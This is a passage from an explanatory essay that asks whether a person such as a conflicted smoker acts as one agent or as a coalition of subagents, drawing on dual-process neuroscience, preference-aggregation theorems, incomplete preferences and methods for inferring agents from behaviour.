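People usually show a mixture. A win makes them more likely to repeat their choice of ship whichever planet it reached, but the effect is smaller after a rare flight. Researchers describe the mixture by giving the model-based value of each ship a weight *w* and the model-free value the remaining weight, 1 − *w*:

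*Q* = *w Q*(model-based) + (1 − *w*) *Q*(model-free).

Suppose that after the surprising win the player values A's usual planet at 0.4 and B's at 0.6. The model-based value of A is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the model-based value of B is 0.54. If the stored model-free values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the player leans towards A when *w* is below about 0.56 and towards B when it is above.

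Both values in this formula estimate the same thing, the chance of treasure, and the weight describes how much each estimate influences a choice. The player has no reason to care which controller determines that choice. So although the formula resembles a rule for aggregating the values of two subagents, its weight doesn't represent how much consideration each controller deserves.

Researchers can change how much people rely on model-based control. Kool and colleagues report that people who had to remember numbers during the two-step task showed almost no model-based control, and that disrupting part of the right prefrontal cortex made people rely more on habit. Fudenberg and Levine explain Shiv and Fedorikhin's cake experiment by a short-run self that is harder to restrain when people have digits to remember. The two-step result suggests a simpler explanation, that a busy person may choose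 by a method that takes less mental effort, without any change in what they want.

### Are the mixed results real?

Some of the apparent mixture may come from people who misunderstand the game. In a 2020 blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe an early version of their experiment in which winning sometimes seemed to make players less likely to repeat a choice, a result neither controller could explain. After they rewrote the instructions as a story that explained the rare transitions, the signs of model-free learning disappeared. Their early samples were small. A 2018 poster reported 21 people in a version with magic carpets and 24 in one with spaceships.

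Feher da Silva and Hare simulated players who always planned but had a wrong model of the game in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). The standard analysis misclassified these players as partly model-free. They also found that many real players misunderstood the game. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), they showed that the opposite error is also possible, because small changes to the design can make a purely model-free player look like a planner.

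Yet people may learn without a model when nobody gives them one. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave players a simplified game with almost no instructions. At first, players repeated choices that had led to a reward, regardless of how they had reached it. After three sessions of 300 rounds each, only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed clear model-based control. This control increased sharply once the researchers explained the game. Three kinds of simulated planner with mistaken models of the game fitted the uninstructed play worse than the standard controllers did.

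Even in the first session, the players pressed the next key faster after a common transition than after a rare one, taking about 0.40 seconds on average instead of 0.51. So something in their brains was already predicting where each choice would lead, although their choices showed no sign of it. This small division within an intact brain is one of information rather than values, because using the prediction would only have won the players more money.

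This dispute matters more for the number of controllers than for the number of agents, because on both accounts the players were trying to win. If Feher da Silva and Hare are right, the two-step task gives little evidence that well-instructed people use even a second method of choice. If Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues are right, people can use either method, depending on what they have been able to learn.

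Collins and Cockburn doubt that two controllers are the right parts to look for. A planner has to discover which situations are possible, learn what leads to what, work out how good each result is and decide how to act on these values. A model-free learner has to do some of this too. A change that makes someone look less model-based might affect any one of these jobs. An animal that keeps pressing for spoiled food may have no plan, or it may be planning with an old goal or a faulty model. The brain can also mix the two methods, by planning two steps ahead and using a stored value for everything after that.

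One of those shared jobs, turning an experience such as eating a slice of apple into an amount of reward, bears directly on the coalition model. Collins and Cockburn leave open whether the brain does this once for both controllers or separately for each. If it does this once, the controllers share one set of values. If it does this separately, they could assign different values to an apple even when both have learned everything there is to know about apples.

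### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig go further than Collins and Cockburn and take reward out of habit altogether. In *Habits without values* (2019), they propose that an action becomes habitual through repetition, whether or not it turns out well. If *H* is the strength of the habit of doing something in a given situation, a simple version of their rule for an action just taken is

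*H* ← *H* + *α*(1 − *H*).

The rule resembles the one for the poisoned cheese, except that a fixed 1 replaces the reward *r*. For actions the animal could have taken but didn't, a 0 replaces the 1, so those habits weaken. The animal needs some other process to find the rewarding action first, but after enough repetition the habit can sustain itself. The model reproduces the main signs of habit, including continued pressing for food the animal no longer wants. It also explains why people in choice experiments tend to repeat their choices for no obvious gain. A later review, *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, uses evidence from social psychology, health research and animal learning to support the claim that habits don't depend on goals.

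On the older account, the smoker's habit contains an estimate of how good cigarettes are, but on this one it contains only a record that he usually reaches for the drawer after dinner. The habit then has no utility function to extract, so there is no subagent whose share of his life we would have to settle. That counts in favour of the unified model or the one-part view, but only to the extent that habit explains his smoking. Habit explains it well when he lights a cigarette without noticing, but poorly when he finds the usual shop closed and works out which petrol station is still open.

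### One value scale or two?

Brain scans offer a more direct way to look for two sets of values. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned people who were choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In some choices the sooner reward was available the same day, and in others both were weeks away. Areas that respond strongly to reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one reward was immediate. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay. When this second group was more active relative to the first, people tended to choose the later reward.

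McClure and his colleagues interpreted this as two systems that value rewards differently, an impatient one that cares especially about immediate rewards and a patient one that cares about all of them. The result fits Laibson's formula for impatience, in which a reward worth *u* today is worth

*βδ*ᵗ*u*

if it arrives after *t* periods. The factor *δ* is ordinary exponential discounting, and *β*, which is less than 1, is an extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate. It also fits Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doers remarkably well, and would be good evidence for a coalition if it held up.

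But an immediate reward is usually worth more to people than the same reward later, so a single system that measured value would also be more active when a reward was immediate. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested these two explanations by offering people $20 immediately or a larger amount after a delay. Because the immediate offer was always $20, changes in brain activity reflected what the delayed offer was worth to them. Activity in the supposedly impatient areas rose and fell with that value. It also matched each person's own patience, falling faster with delay in people whose choices were less patient. An impatient system in conflict with a patient one should discount delayed rewards more steeply than the person does, but Kable and Glimcher found no sign of this.

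Their result fits other evidence that the brain compares different goods on a common scale. Nathaniel Daw's lecture slides collect experiments in which overlapping areas respond to attractive faces, preferred soft drinks, money, food smells and juice. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 206 imaging studies, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Kable found that activity in the ventral striatum and the lower medial prefrontal cortex increased with value. This held both when people were choosing and when they received something, and for money as well as for rewards such as food. Dino Levy and Glimcher reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from a smaller set of studies.

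These findings are the strongest support for the unified model in dual-process research, because they let an analyst measure a person's values without relying entirely on interpreting their choices. But they are also compatible with a coalition. Each point in a brain scan averages over very many neurons, and neighbouring neurons might encode different values. Even a true common scale doesn't imply a single agent, since bids in an auction are all in dollars, whatever the bidders want and however many there are. The interests in Ainslie's theory compete in a similar market, so the scans fit his theory as well as they fit a single planner. A scan of the smoker might show one signal that is stronger for health at seven in the morning and stronger for a cigarette at nine in the evening.

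### Two dopamine studies from 2025

Since the 1990s, the usual account of reward learning has been that dopamine's main role is to signal the reward prediction error, the difference between actual and expected reward. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This error is the quantity *r* − *Q* in the rule for the poisoned cheese. Two 2025 papers in *Nature* complicate this account in different ways.

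Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. They measured dopamine in the tail (the back part) of the striatum and found that it signalled how unexpected a movement was given the mouse's past behaviour, regardless of the movement's value. They call this signal an action prediction error. By manipulating it, they showed that it strengthens the link between a sound and the movement that follows. In their simulations, a mouse couldn't learn from this signal alone which movement earned a reward. It first had to learn that from the ordinary reward signal, and the action signal then made the successful response more stable.

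This is close to the mechanism that *Habits without values* proposed, since an action prediction error is the quantity 1 − *H* in its learning rule. It makes that account of habit more credible, and it makes treating each habit as a small agent harder to justify. It is also evidence for a second learning process in the brain, but not for a second set of values. However, the evidence comes from mice making one kind of movement, and people may also form habits in other ways.

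Findings from Paul Masset and colleagues fit the coalition model better. They recorded single dopamine neurons in mice and measured how much each neuron's response shrank as the delay before a reward grew. Some neurons discounted delay steeply and others only slightly. A neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another, so the discount rate seems to be a property of the individual cell.

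Mixing different discount rates can produce the reversals that Ainslie described. Suppose one estimate of a reward falls by a quarter for each year of delay and another falls by three-quarters, and that a brain averages them. Ainslie's choices between $50 and $100 then come out like this:

| Reward | Patient estimate | Impatient estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 in 1 year | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
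| $100 in 3 years | 42.2 | 1.6 | 21.9 |
| $50 in 4 years | 15.8 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| $100 in 6 years | 17.8 | 0.02 | 8.9 |

The patient estimate is higher for the $100 in both choices, and the impatient estimate is higher for the $50 in both, but the average of the two is higher for the $100 in one choice and for the $50 in the other. With many discount rates, exponentially distributed so that higher rates are rarer, the average of the estimates follows exactly Ainslie's hyperbolic curve.

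A coalition theorist could say that the table describes a patient agent and an impatient agent, each consistent over time, whose compromise is inconsistent. This is a stronger case for several agents than the poisoned cheese, because more experience wouldn't bring the two estimates together. The two agents could expect exactly the same events and still differ over how much a distant reward matters. But Masset and his colleagues give a reason for a single agent to have such neurons. A learner with one discount rate can't tell a small reward soon from a large reward later if the two have the same discounted value. By comparing estimates at several rates, it can work out both the size of a reward and when it is coming. On that reading, a neuron with a short horizon provides information rather than expressing a preference, much like a cell in the eye that responds only to red light. The recordings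 covered delays of seconds, and nobody knows whether the same neurons explain a man's change of mind between morning and evening.

### Controllers, estimates and agents

The animal experiments are good evidence for several controllers, since some injuries remove planning but spare habit, and others do the reverse. The case in people is weaker but still reasonable. It is also reasonable to attribute several value estimates to one brain, because a stored value can be out of date and dopamine neurons differ in how much they discount delayed rewards. But several agents would require controllers with aims of their own, and the three controllers mostly lack them. The model-free controller represents the value of outcomes but not the outcomes themselves, and a habit built by repetition represents neither. The Pavlovian controller comes closest, because its preferences are built in and don't change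 when they prove useless. However, if approaching food were enough to make it an agent, the reflex of blinking at a puff of air would count as one too.

Lasting disagreement would be better evidence of more than one agent, though it is harder to interpret here than in the split-brain cases, because we can't directly give a model-free controller the planner's information. The controller learns only from what follows its actions, and lung cancer may come thirty years after a cigarette. A smoker's habit and his plans could therefore conflict all his life even if both estimated the same utility. Nicotine may make this worse. David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs keep triggering the brain's learning signal even when the reward is fully expected, which would raise the stored value of smoking with every cigarette. If so, the high value would be an error that more smoking could not correct.

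The smoker's two sides also don't match the controllers. He can plan to satisfy his craving, as when he goes to the petrol station, and his concern for his health can work through habits, such as emptying the drawer each morning. Kool and colleagues note that the controllers often cooperate and that a habit can select the goal for a plan, so the smoker might seek a cigarette after dinner out of habit and then plan a trip to get one. Even if only the model-based system's values counted, as Muehlhauser suggests they might, the craving would therefore not automatically be excluded.

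If the smoker is a coalition, its members are more like Ainslie's interests, which seek different things but share all of the smoker's methods for getting them. The dual-process experiments don't rule out such interests, but they aren't a good way to find them, because each gives its subject only one thing to seek, such as food for a rat or treasure for a player.

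## How could anyone tell a coalition from a single agent?

A better experiment would offer someone several things they might want and record which ones they pursue. Even then, two subagents that always settle their differences in the same way could make exactly the same choices as a single agent.

### When two parts choose like one agent

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem to this effect in 1955, although he was thinking of the members of a society and not the parts of a mind. He assumed that each member, and the society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. He also assumed that if all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the society. It follows that the society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions. For two parts of a mind, this is

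*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂,

apart from a constant that affects no choice.

The argument starts from two numbers for each lottery, its expected utility to the smoker's craving part and to his health part. If two lotteries have the same two numbers, both parts are indifferent between them, so the pair of parts must be too. *U* therefore depends only on those numbers. A coin toss between two lotteries has the average of their numbers, and because the pair of parts follows expected utility theory, the coin toss's *U* must also be the average of the two lotteries' *U* values. *U* can meet this condition for every lottery only if it is a weighted sum of the two numbers.

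In the first version of the smoker's case, a pack a day was worth 10 to the craving part and 0 to the health part, one cigarette was worth 5 and 7, and none was worth 0 and 10. If the parts add up their points, they choose exactly like a single agent with utilities of 10, 12 and 10, even when the options are gambles. An observer couldn't work out the parts' values from those totals, because parts that valued the three outcomes at 6 and 4, 6 and 6, and 9 and 1 would produce the same ones.

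This works only if the weights stay fixed. Suppose the health part has 80 per cent of the weight in the morning and the craving part has 80 per cent in the evening. In the morning, smoking no cigarettes scores 8, smoking one scores 6.6 and smoking a pack scores 2. In the evening, the scores are 2, 5.4 and 8. No fixed ranking fits both times of day. But a single agent of the kind Byrnes describes could change its ranking in the same way, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the man has two subagents.

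### Parts with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members agree on the probabilities, since they all face the same lotteries. Suppose a friend invites the smoker to a party. His craving part is 80 per cent sure that the guests will share cigarettes, and his health part is 80 per cent sure that the host has banned smoking. A smoky party is worth 4 points to the craving part and −4 to the health part, a smoke-free party is worth the reverse, and the journey costs each part 1 point. Each part expects

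0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 points,

so both want to go. Yet an agent with the average of their utilities would get −1 from either kind of party and would stay at home whatever it believed.

The economist Philippe Mongin called this agreement spurious unanimity, since the parts agree only because they disagree about the facts. In *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995), he showed that if the members differ in both beliefs and utilities, a combined ranking that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity generally has to copy one member's ranking. Under a stricter version of unanimity, generally no such ranking exists. There are some exceptions when the members' beliefs or utilities are related in special ways.

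An observer could therefore detect a coalition that respected every unanimous preference, but would need to see many of its choices, including bets that showed how likely the man thought a smoky party was. A single choice would not be enough, because some belief and some utility function can explain why anyone goes to a party.

A less strict coalition could be harder to tell from a single agent. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that a group shouldn't be bound by spurious unanimity, as when two men both want a duel only because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. They require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only where the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utilities and beliefs are then weighted combinations of the members', and at any one moment it chooses like a single agent.

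New information can still reveal a coalition. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds numbers to the duel. The first man will win if he is stronger, and the second will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
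| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both men then learn that nobody has a better weapon. A single agent with the average beliefs would now put the probability that the first man is stronger at 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. But the two men update separately, to 0.94 and 0.50, which average only 0.72. With Dietrich's utilities, the single agent would now favour the duel, while the averaging group would still oppose it. Dietrich proves that a group can avoid this mismatch by multiplying its members' probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the member's weight, and rescaling the results. A coalition that combined beliefs this way would update them as a single agent does.

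These tests are more promising for split-brain patients than for the smoker, because the smoker's craving and fear draw on the same memories, which leaves little room for conflicting beliefs about facts.

### Parts with different discount rates

The smoker's parts are more likely to differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose a patient part multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each period of delay and an impatient part multiplies it by 0.5. Their average factor is 0.70 after one period, 0.53 after two and 0.427 after three. A single exponential discounter who started at 0.70 would continue with 0.49 and 0.343, so the pair's average falls more slowly.

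| Reward | Patient part | Impatient part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 13 after 1 period | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 after 2 periods | 8.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 13 after 3 periods | 9.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Each part is consistent on its own, but averaging the two produces inconsistent preferences, as with the dopamine neurons that discount at different rates. The pair prefers 10 now to 13 one period later, but prefers 13 after three periods to 10 after two.

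The reversal can occur without averaging. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider groups whose members discount exponentially at different rates. If such a group's ranking respects unanimity and is consistent over time, it must follow one member's ranking. Majority voting doesn't help, because it leads to cycles. Jackson and Yariv suggest that inconsistency in individual people might arise from several motives with different time preferences.

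Their laboratory experiment shows why we can't infer several agents from the inconsistency. Each participant chose a series of payments for other people who discounted the future at different rates. Three-quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. Yet each was one person weighing several sets of preferences. The smoker may also be one person, weighing several desires of his own.

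A coalition can also avoid the reversal. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv assume that a group judges the future in the same way at every date. If the weights change at the right speed, the group can be consistent without a dictator. Member *i*'s weight after *t* periods has to be proportional to

*w*ᵢ*β*ᵢᵗ,

where *w*ᵢ is the starting weight and *β*ᵢ is the member's discount factor. If the patient and impatient parts start with equal weights, the patient part must have 76 per cent after two periods. The pair then values 13 a period later at about 10.5 and sticks to its plan to wait. Shifting weights can therefore make a coalition look more like a single agent, although they had the opposite effect in the smoker's mornings and evenings.

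Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a simulated animal out of many such parts. Each "micro-agent" had its own estimate of the state of the world, its own learned values and its own exponential discount factor, picked at random between 0 and 1. The animal chose its actions by combining their estimates in a vote. If *γ* is a micro-agent's discount factor, the average weight on a reward after a delay of *D* is

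∫₀¹ *γ*ᴰ d*γ* = 1 / (1 + *D*),

which is Ainslie's hyperbolic formula with *k* equal to 1.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave a simulated animal two levers and adjusted the delay on one until the animal pressed both equally often. Suppose one reward is twice as large as the other. If the smaller reward is delayed by another second, an exponential discounter will accept one extra second of delay for the larger reward, but a hyperbolic discounter will accept two. The animal behaved like the hyperbolic discounter.

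Hyperbolic choices could come from one process that follows Ainslie's formula or from many that each discount exponentially. A limited number of these micro-agents would produce only an approximately hyperbolic curve, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that enough data might reveal the difference. Even that wouldn't establish a coalition, because their micro-agents all receive the same rewards and none can act alone. They resemble a panel of forecasters more than a group of people with rival aims.

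### Preferences with gaps

An agent with a single utility function can compare any two options, a property called completeness. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who found completeness the most doubtful axiom of utility theory and hard to accept even as an ideal. The smoker might have no preference between a pack a day and giving up. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would switch for a small bribe, while someone whose preferences have a gap may refuse the bribe in either direction.

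In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that we can describe such a person by a set of utility functions. If the person satisfies the other standard axioms, they consider a lottery *p* at least as good as a lottery *q* exactly when

Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*)

for every utility function *u* in the set. The smoker's two parts could form such a set. They disagree about a pack and no cigarettes, so he has no preference between those. A coin toss between them is worth 5 points to each part, whereas one cigarette a day is worth 5 to the craving part and 7 to the health part. He therefore prefers one cigarette a day to the coin toss.

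The number of utility functions in the set doesn't tell us how many subagents with vetoes there are. If we added a third subagent whose utilities were the average of the other two, it would never disagree when they agreed, so no choice would change. A person may also fail to rank two options simply because they know too little about them, without any conflict between subagents. In *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, the "selves" are an optimistic and a pessimistic assessment of the same uncertain option.

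John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would trade either for a pizza with both toppings. A two-member committee could behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushrooms, and both had to approve every trade. Wentworth argues that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences that don't form a cycle. The minimum number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is two in the pizza example.

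Committees can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth's example is a financial market, which can be hard to exploit even though it has no utility function of its own. Its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. Human behaviour also depends on its history, so he proposed that a person approximates a committee of agents who each maximise utility. He would bet that an AI able to calculate the preferences in a complete brain scan would find several negotiating optimisers rather than one.

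The smoker fits this proposal poorly. A committee with vetoes would leave him with whatever he had, but he throws away his cigarettes and then pays to replace them, so his preferences are circular. We could remove the circularity by treating a pack in the morning and a pack in the evening as different things, but the same trick would make any behaviour look consistent. A reader of the post similarly observed that people who act against their better judgement seem to contain groups of subagents fighting for control. The smoker's parts take turns instead of blocking each other as they do in Wentworth's theorem.

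Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew his claim that an agent loses nothing by having gaps in its preference ranking. In his new example, John and David share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better if each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

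After enough deals of this kind, the committee would act like an agent with a single utility function. The deals only work if the members keep their promises and agree on which trades are likely to come up. The smoker's parts may not be able to keep such promises, because tonight's craving can't commit tomorrow's to a deal. If they could, his divided behaviour might disappear even though he still had two parts.

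*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes whether an agent needs such deals. Its rule for choosing among plans lets an agent with gaps in its preferences avoid sure losses without passing up sure gains. A commenter on the paper objected that the rule merely fills the gaps at the first step, because the agent's choice of plan settles its later choices. If so, an agent observed only after that step would behave much like one without gaps.

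### Enough selves can explain anything

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), by Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler, shows why it is risky to count subagents from choices alone. In their model, a person has several rankings and can use a different one for each set of options. If there are *n* options in total, *n* − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices.

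Suppose the smoker prefers no cigarettes to a pack, a pack to one cigarette, and one cigarette to none. Offered all three, he takes the pack. No single ranking allows this, but two do:

- a pack, then none, then one cigarette
- one cigarette, then none, then a pack.

The first ranking explains why he takes the pack when he can have anything, and why he prefers it to one cigarette. The second explains his other two choices. The same method works in general. It starts with any option that the person doesn't choose from the full set, such as no cigarettes here. Each other option then gets a ranking that puts it first and "no cigarettes" second. Whenever he chooses one of those other options, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. Whenever he chooses no cigarettes, at least one other option must be missing, and the ranking that puts the missing option first explains the choice.

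If a person chooses once from each pair of three options and once from all three, there are 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking can produce only 6 of them, but each of the 24 fits some pair of rankings. A theory that a person has two selves, without an account of when each is in charge, therefore rules out none of these patterns, so its success in explaining the smoker is no evidence for it.

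A theory of several selves needs further restrictions before anyone can test it. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2015), Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied models in which a definite procedure combines the selves' utilities. With enough selves, these models can still explain any behaviour. But they also measured how far a person's choices depart from a single ranking, and related this to the number of selves a model needs. In one class of models, five selves for each departure, or "mistake", are generally enough. If an analyst fixes the procedure and allows only two or three selves, some patterns of choice would contradict the model, so a good fit is some evidence for it. Shefrin and Thaler's model of a planner and doers is easier to test than an unlimited list of moods, because it specifies what each doer cares about and when it acts.

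### An analyst who assumes one agent

Alexander Peysakhovich examined the opposite mistake, treating two systems as one agent, in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018). He used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make observed behaviour a good plan. He gave the two systems different rewards for a donut and a kale smoothie.

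| Snack | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 |
| Kale | 0 | 1 |

System 2 makes the choice, but overriding System 1 reduces an option's value to System 2 by *ψ* times what System 1 loses. The donut is therefore worth −1 to System 2, while kale is worth 1 − *ψ*, and the person chooses kale if *ψ* is at most 2. If the snack will arrive tomorrow, both systems discount it, System 1 by a factor of 0.6 and System 2 by a factor of 0.99. The limit on *ψ* then rises to 2 × 0.99 / 0.6, or 3.3. A person with a *ψ* of 3 would eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

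In the main experiment, a simulated walker with a *ψ* of 5 moved around a grid containing both snacks. System 1 alone would have gone to the donut, and System 2 alone would have taken the shortest path to the kale. Starting from the corner, the combined walker detoured around the donut to reach the kale. In one version, System 1 wrongly expected to get its way from the next step onwards, so the walker had to override it early and stayed well clear of the donut. In the other, System 1 correctly predicted the rest of the walk, and the walker passed closer to the donut.

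Peysakhovich then generated 50 walks from various starting points for each version and gave them to several learning programs, along with the correct discount factors. The program that modeled the walker as one rational agent inferred that it liked donuts, because walkers that started near the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer a donut to someone whose System 2 would rather have nothing. Programs that used the correct two-system model inferred that only System 1 liked donuts.

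Assuming two systems wasn't enough by itself. The program built for a short-sighted System 1 made the same error as the one-agent program when it analyzed walks by the version that anticipated correctly. The program built for correct anticipation got the order of preferences right when it analyzed walks by the short-sighted version. To recover the parts' values, an analyst therefore has to know how the parts interact as well as how many there are.

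In the version where System 1 anticipates correctly, the walker maximises System 2's total plus *ψ* times System 1's, which is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. An immediate donut is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and immediate kale is worth 1. If both systems discounted at the same rate, a single agent with those two values would behave identically, and nobody could detect the second system from any amount of data. But System 1 discounts delayed rewards more steeply. If both snacks are two steps away, the donut is worth about 0.82 and the kale about 0.98, so the walker prefers kale from a distance and the donut up close, and this reversal due to the difference in discounting is evidence of two systems.

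The claim that the one-agent program got the walker's values wrong also depends on Peysakhovich's assumption that System 2's rewards are the person's true utility. If both systems counted, the donut's positive value would be a fair summary of some of the walker's choices. His experiment used simulated walkers that he had built with two systems, so it shows what could go wrong with real people but not how often it does.

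### How many bits is a second agent worth?

One way to guard against adding agents too freely is to charge for them. Suppose an analyst has to send a colleague a complete record of the smoker's choices in as few bits as possible, where each choice is a yes or no. The analyst can send a model of the smoker and then a list of corrections for the choices that the model gets wrong. If the model is right with probability *q*, an efficient list needs about

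*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits per choice. Imagine that a one-agent model takes 400 bits and is right 80 per cent of the time, while a two-agent model takes 700 bits and is right 95 per cent of the time. The corrections cost 0.722 bits per choice for the first model and 0.286 for the second.

| | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 | 700 |
| Total for 200 choices | 544 | 757 |
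| Total for 1,000 choices | 1,122 | 986 |

With 200 choices, the one-agent description is shorter. The two descriptions are equally long at about 690 choices, and with 1,000 the two-agent description is shorter. The smoker hasn't changed, so the result at 200 choices is a reason for caution about positing a second agent, but it doesn't prove that he lacks one.

The comparison depends on which descriptions the analyst considers. Suppose a one-agent model with an added rule that cigarettes become more attractive after six in the evening takes 450 bits and is also right 95 per cent of the time. It needs 507 bits in total for 200 choices and 736 for 1,000, fewer than either of the other models. To justify the second agent, the analyst would have to find behaviour that the evening rule doesn't predict, such as the smoker paying for a lock or hiding money from himself. The lengths also depend on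 the language used for the descriptions, because adding a second agent takes fewer bits in a language that already has a short expression for "agent".

Ku's criterion of compression applies to the brain's transition rule as well as to a person's choices. A complete causal model of a brain contains far more to predict than a thousand purchases do, so the few hundred extra bits needed to describe a second agent would hardly matter. If the second agent improved the predictions at all consistently, it would soon save more bits than its description added. The same would be true of a third agent, and of many mechanisms that aren't agents. With that much data, the added description length does little to prevent counting too many parts.

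The principle of charity could favour either one agent or several. A fifth of the smoker's choices count as mistakes under the one-agent model, but most of those become sensible choices by the craving part under the two-agent model, so each part looks more rational than the single agent did. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would give every purchase its own perfectly rational agent. Davidson, however, applies charity to the whole person, which favours finding one mostly coherent set of beliefs. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to look for coherence in the whole person or in each part before charity can help determine the number of agents.

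Ambition is the demand to explain as much of the brain as possible. The two-agent model does better on this criterion if the analyst scores its two algorithms together, because they explain 95 per cent of the choices instead of 80. The single-agent model does better if each algorithm is scored separately, since neither of the two explains the whole day. Anyone who extended Ku's construction to subagents would have to choose between these ways of scoring a set of algorithms, and that choice could determine how many agents they attribute to the brain.

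### Changing what the choices lead to

All these methods look for patterns in what a person does or would do. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) start instead from the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A mouse would change its route if someone moved the cheese, but a thrown stone would follow the same path whatever it was going to hit.

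Their algorithm finds causes by experiment. For each pair of variables, it holds everything else fixed, changes one and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. Some of the variables describe ordinary events, such as whether the smoker buys cigarettes. Others describe the mechanisms behind those events, such as his policy for buying cigarettes or the amount of relief a cigarette gives. An arrow from the relief mechanism to the buying policy suggests that he buys cigarettes for the relief.

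The algorithm also separates ends from means by cutting a variable off from its effects. The smoker responds to the shop's opening hours, but if the shop stopped selling cigarettes, he would no longer care when it was open. Once the algorithm has found which decisions respond to which ends, it can group the decisions into agents.

In the smoker's case, this approach gives the coalition model a test it could fail. Suppose relief on a hard evening is again worth 10 points and the trip to the shop subtracts 1, but a doctor convinces him that smoking does 10 points of harm instead of 6. A single agent would stop going out even on hard evenings, since 10 − 10 − 1 is negative. The craving part would still go, because it ignores the harm and gains 9 points.

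| Change | Single agent | Two subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking becomes more harmful | Stops buying in the evening | Craving part keeps buying |
| Smoking becomes harmless | Stops throwing packs away | Health part stops throwing packs away |

Only the first change separates the two models, and only if the experimenter holds the other decisions fixed. If cigarettes stopped giving relief, the health part might stop emptying the drawer simply because it no longer expected the craving part to smoke. Someone who saw the morning routine change might wrongly conclude that the health part cared about relief. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter would have to change how much relief a cigarette gave while keeping the smoker's evening behaviour the same, and see whether the morning routine still changed.

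*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* requires the analyst to specify which variables could represent utilities, and that its result depends on how the analyst draws the model. A diagram of the mouse with separate variables for the mechanisms contains an agent, but an essentially identical diagram without them does not. Similarly, an analyst who recorded only the smoker's weekly cigarette count would have no separate morning and evening decisions to assign to different agents.

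*Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. A system scores higher the better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal. This suits a craving that leads a man to plan a trip to the shop on some evenings and is only a faint urge on others. But the score doesn't determine how many agents there are. If the whole man and his craving both scored fairly high, an analyst would need another rule to decide whether to count the man, his parts or both.

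Interventions on outcomes also can't distinguish every coalition from a single agent. If each part's weight stayed the same across decisions and both parts discounted the future equally, each decision would respond to relief and harm just as a single agent's would, and Harsanyi's equivalence would apply again. The experimenter would then have to intervene inside the brain, for example by suppressing whatever represents the smoker's fear for his lungs and checking whether the remaining system still planned ahead for cigarettes, found new ways to get them when the usual shop was closed, and resisted attempts to change what it wanted.

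## Could one part's values stand for the whole person's?

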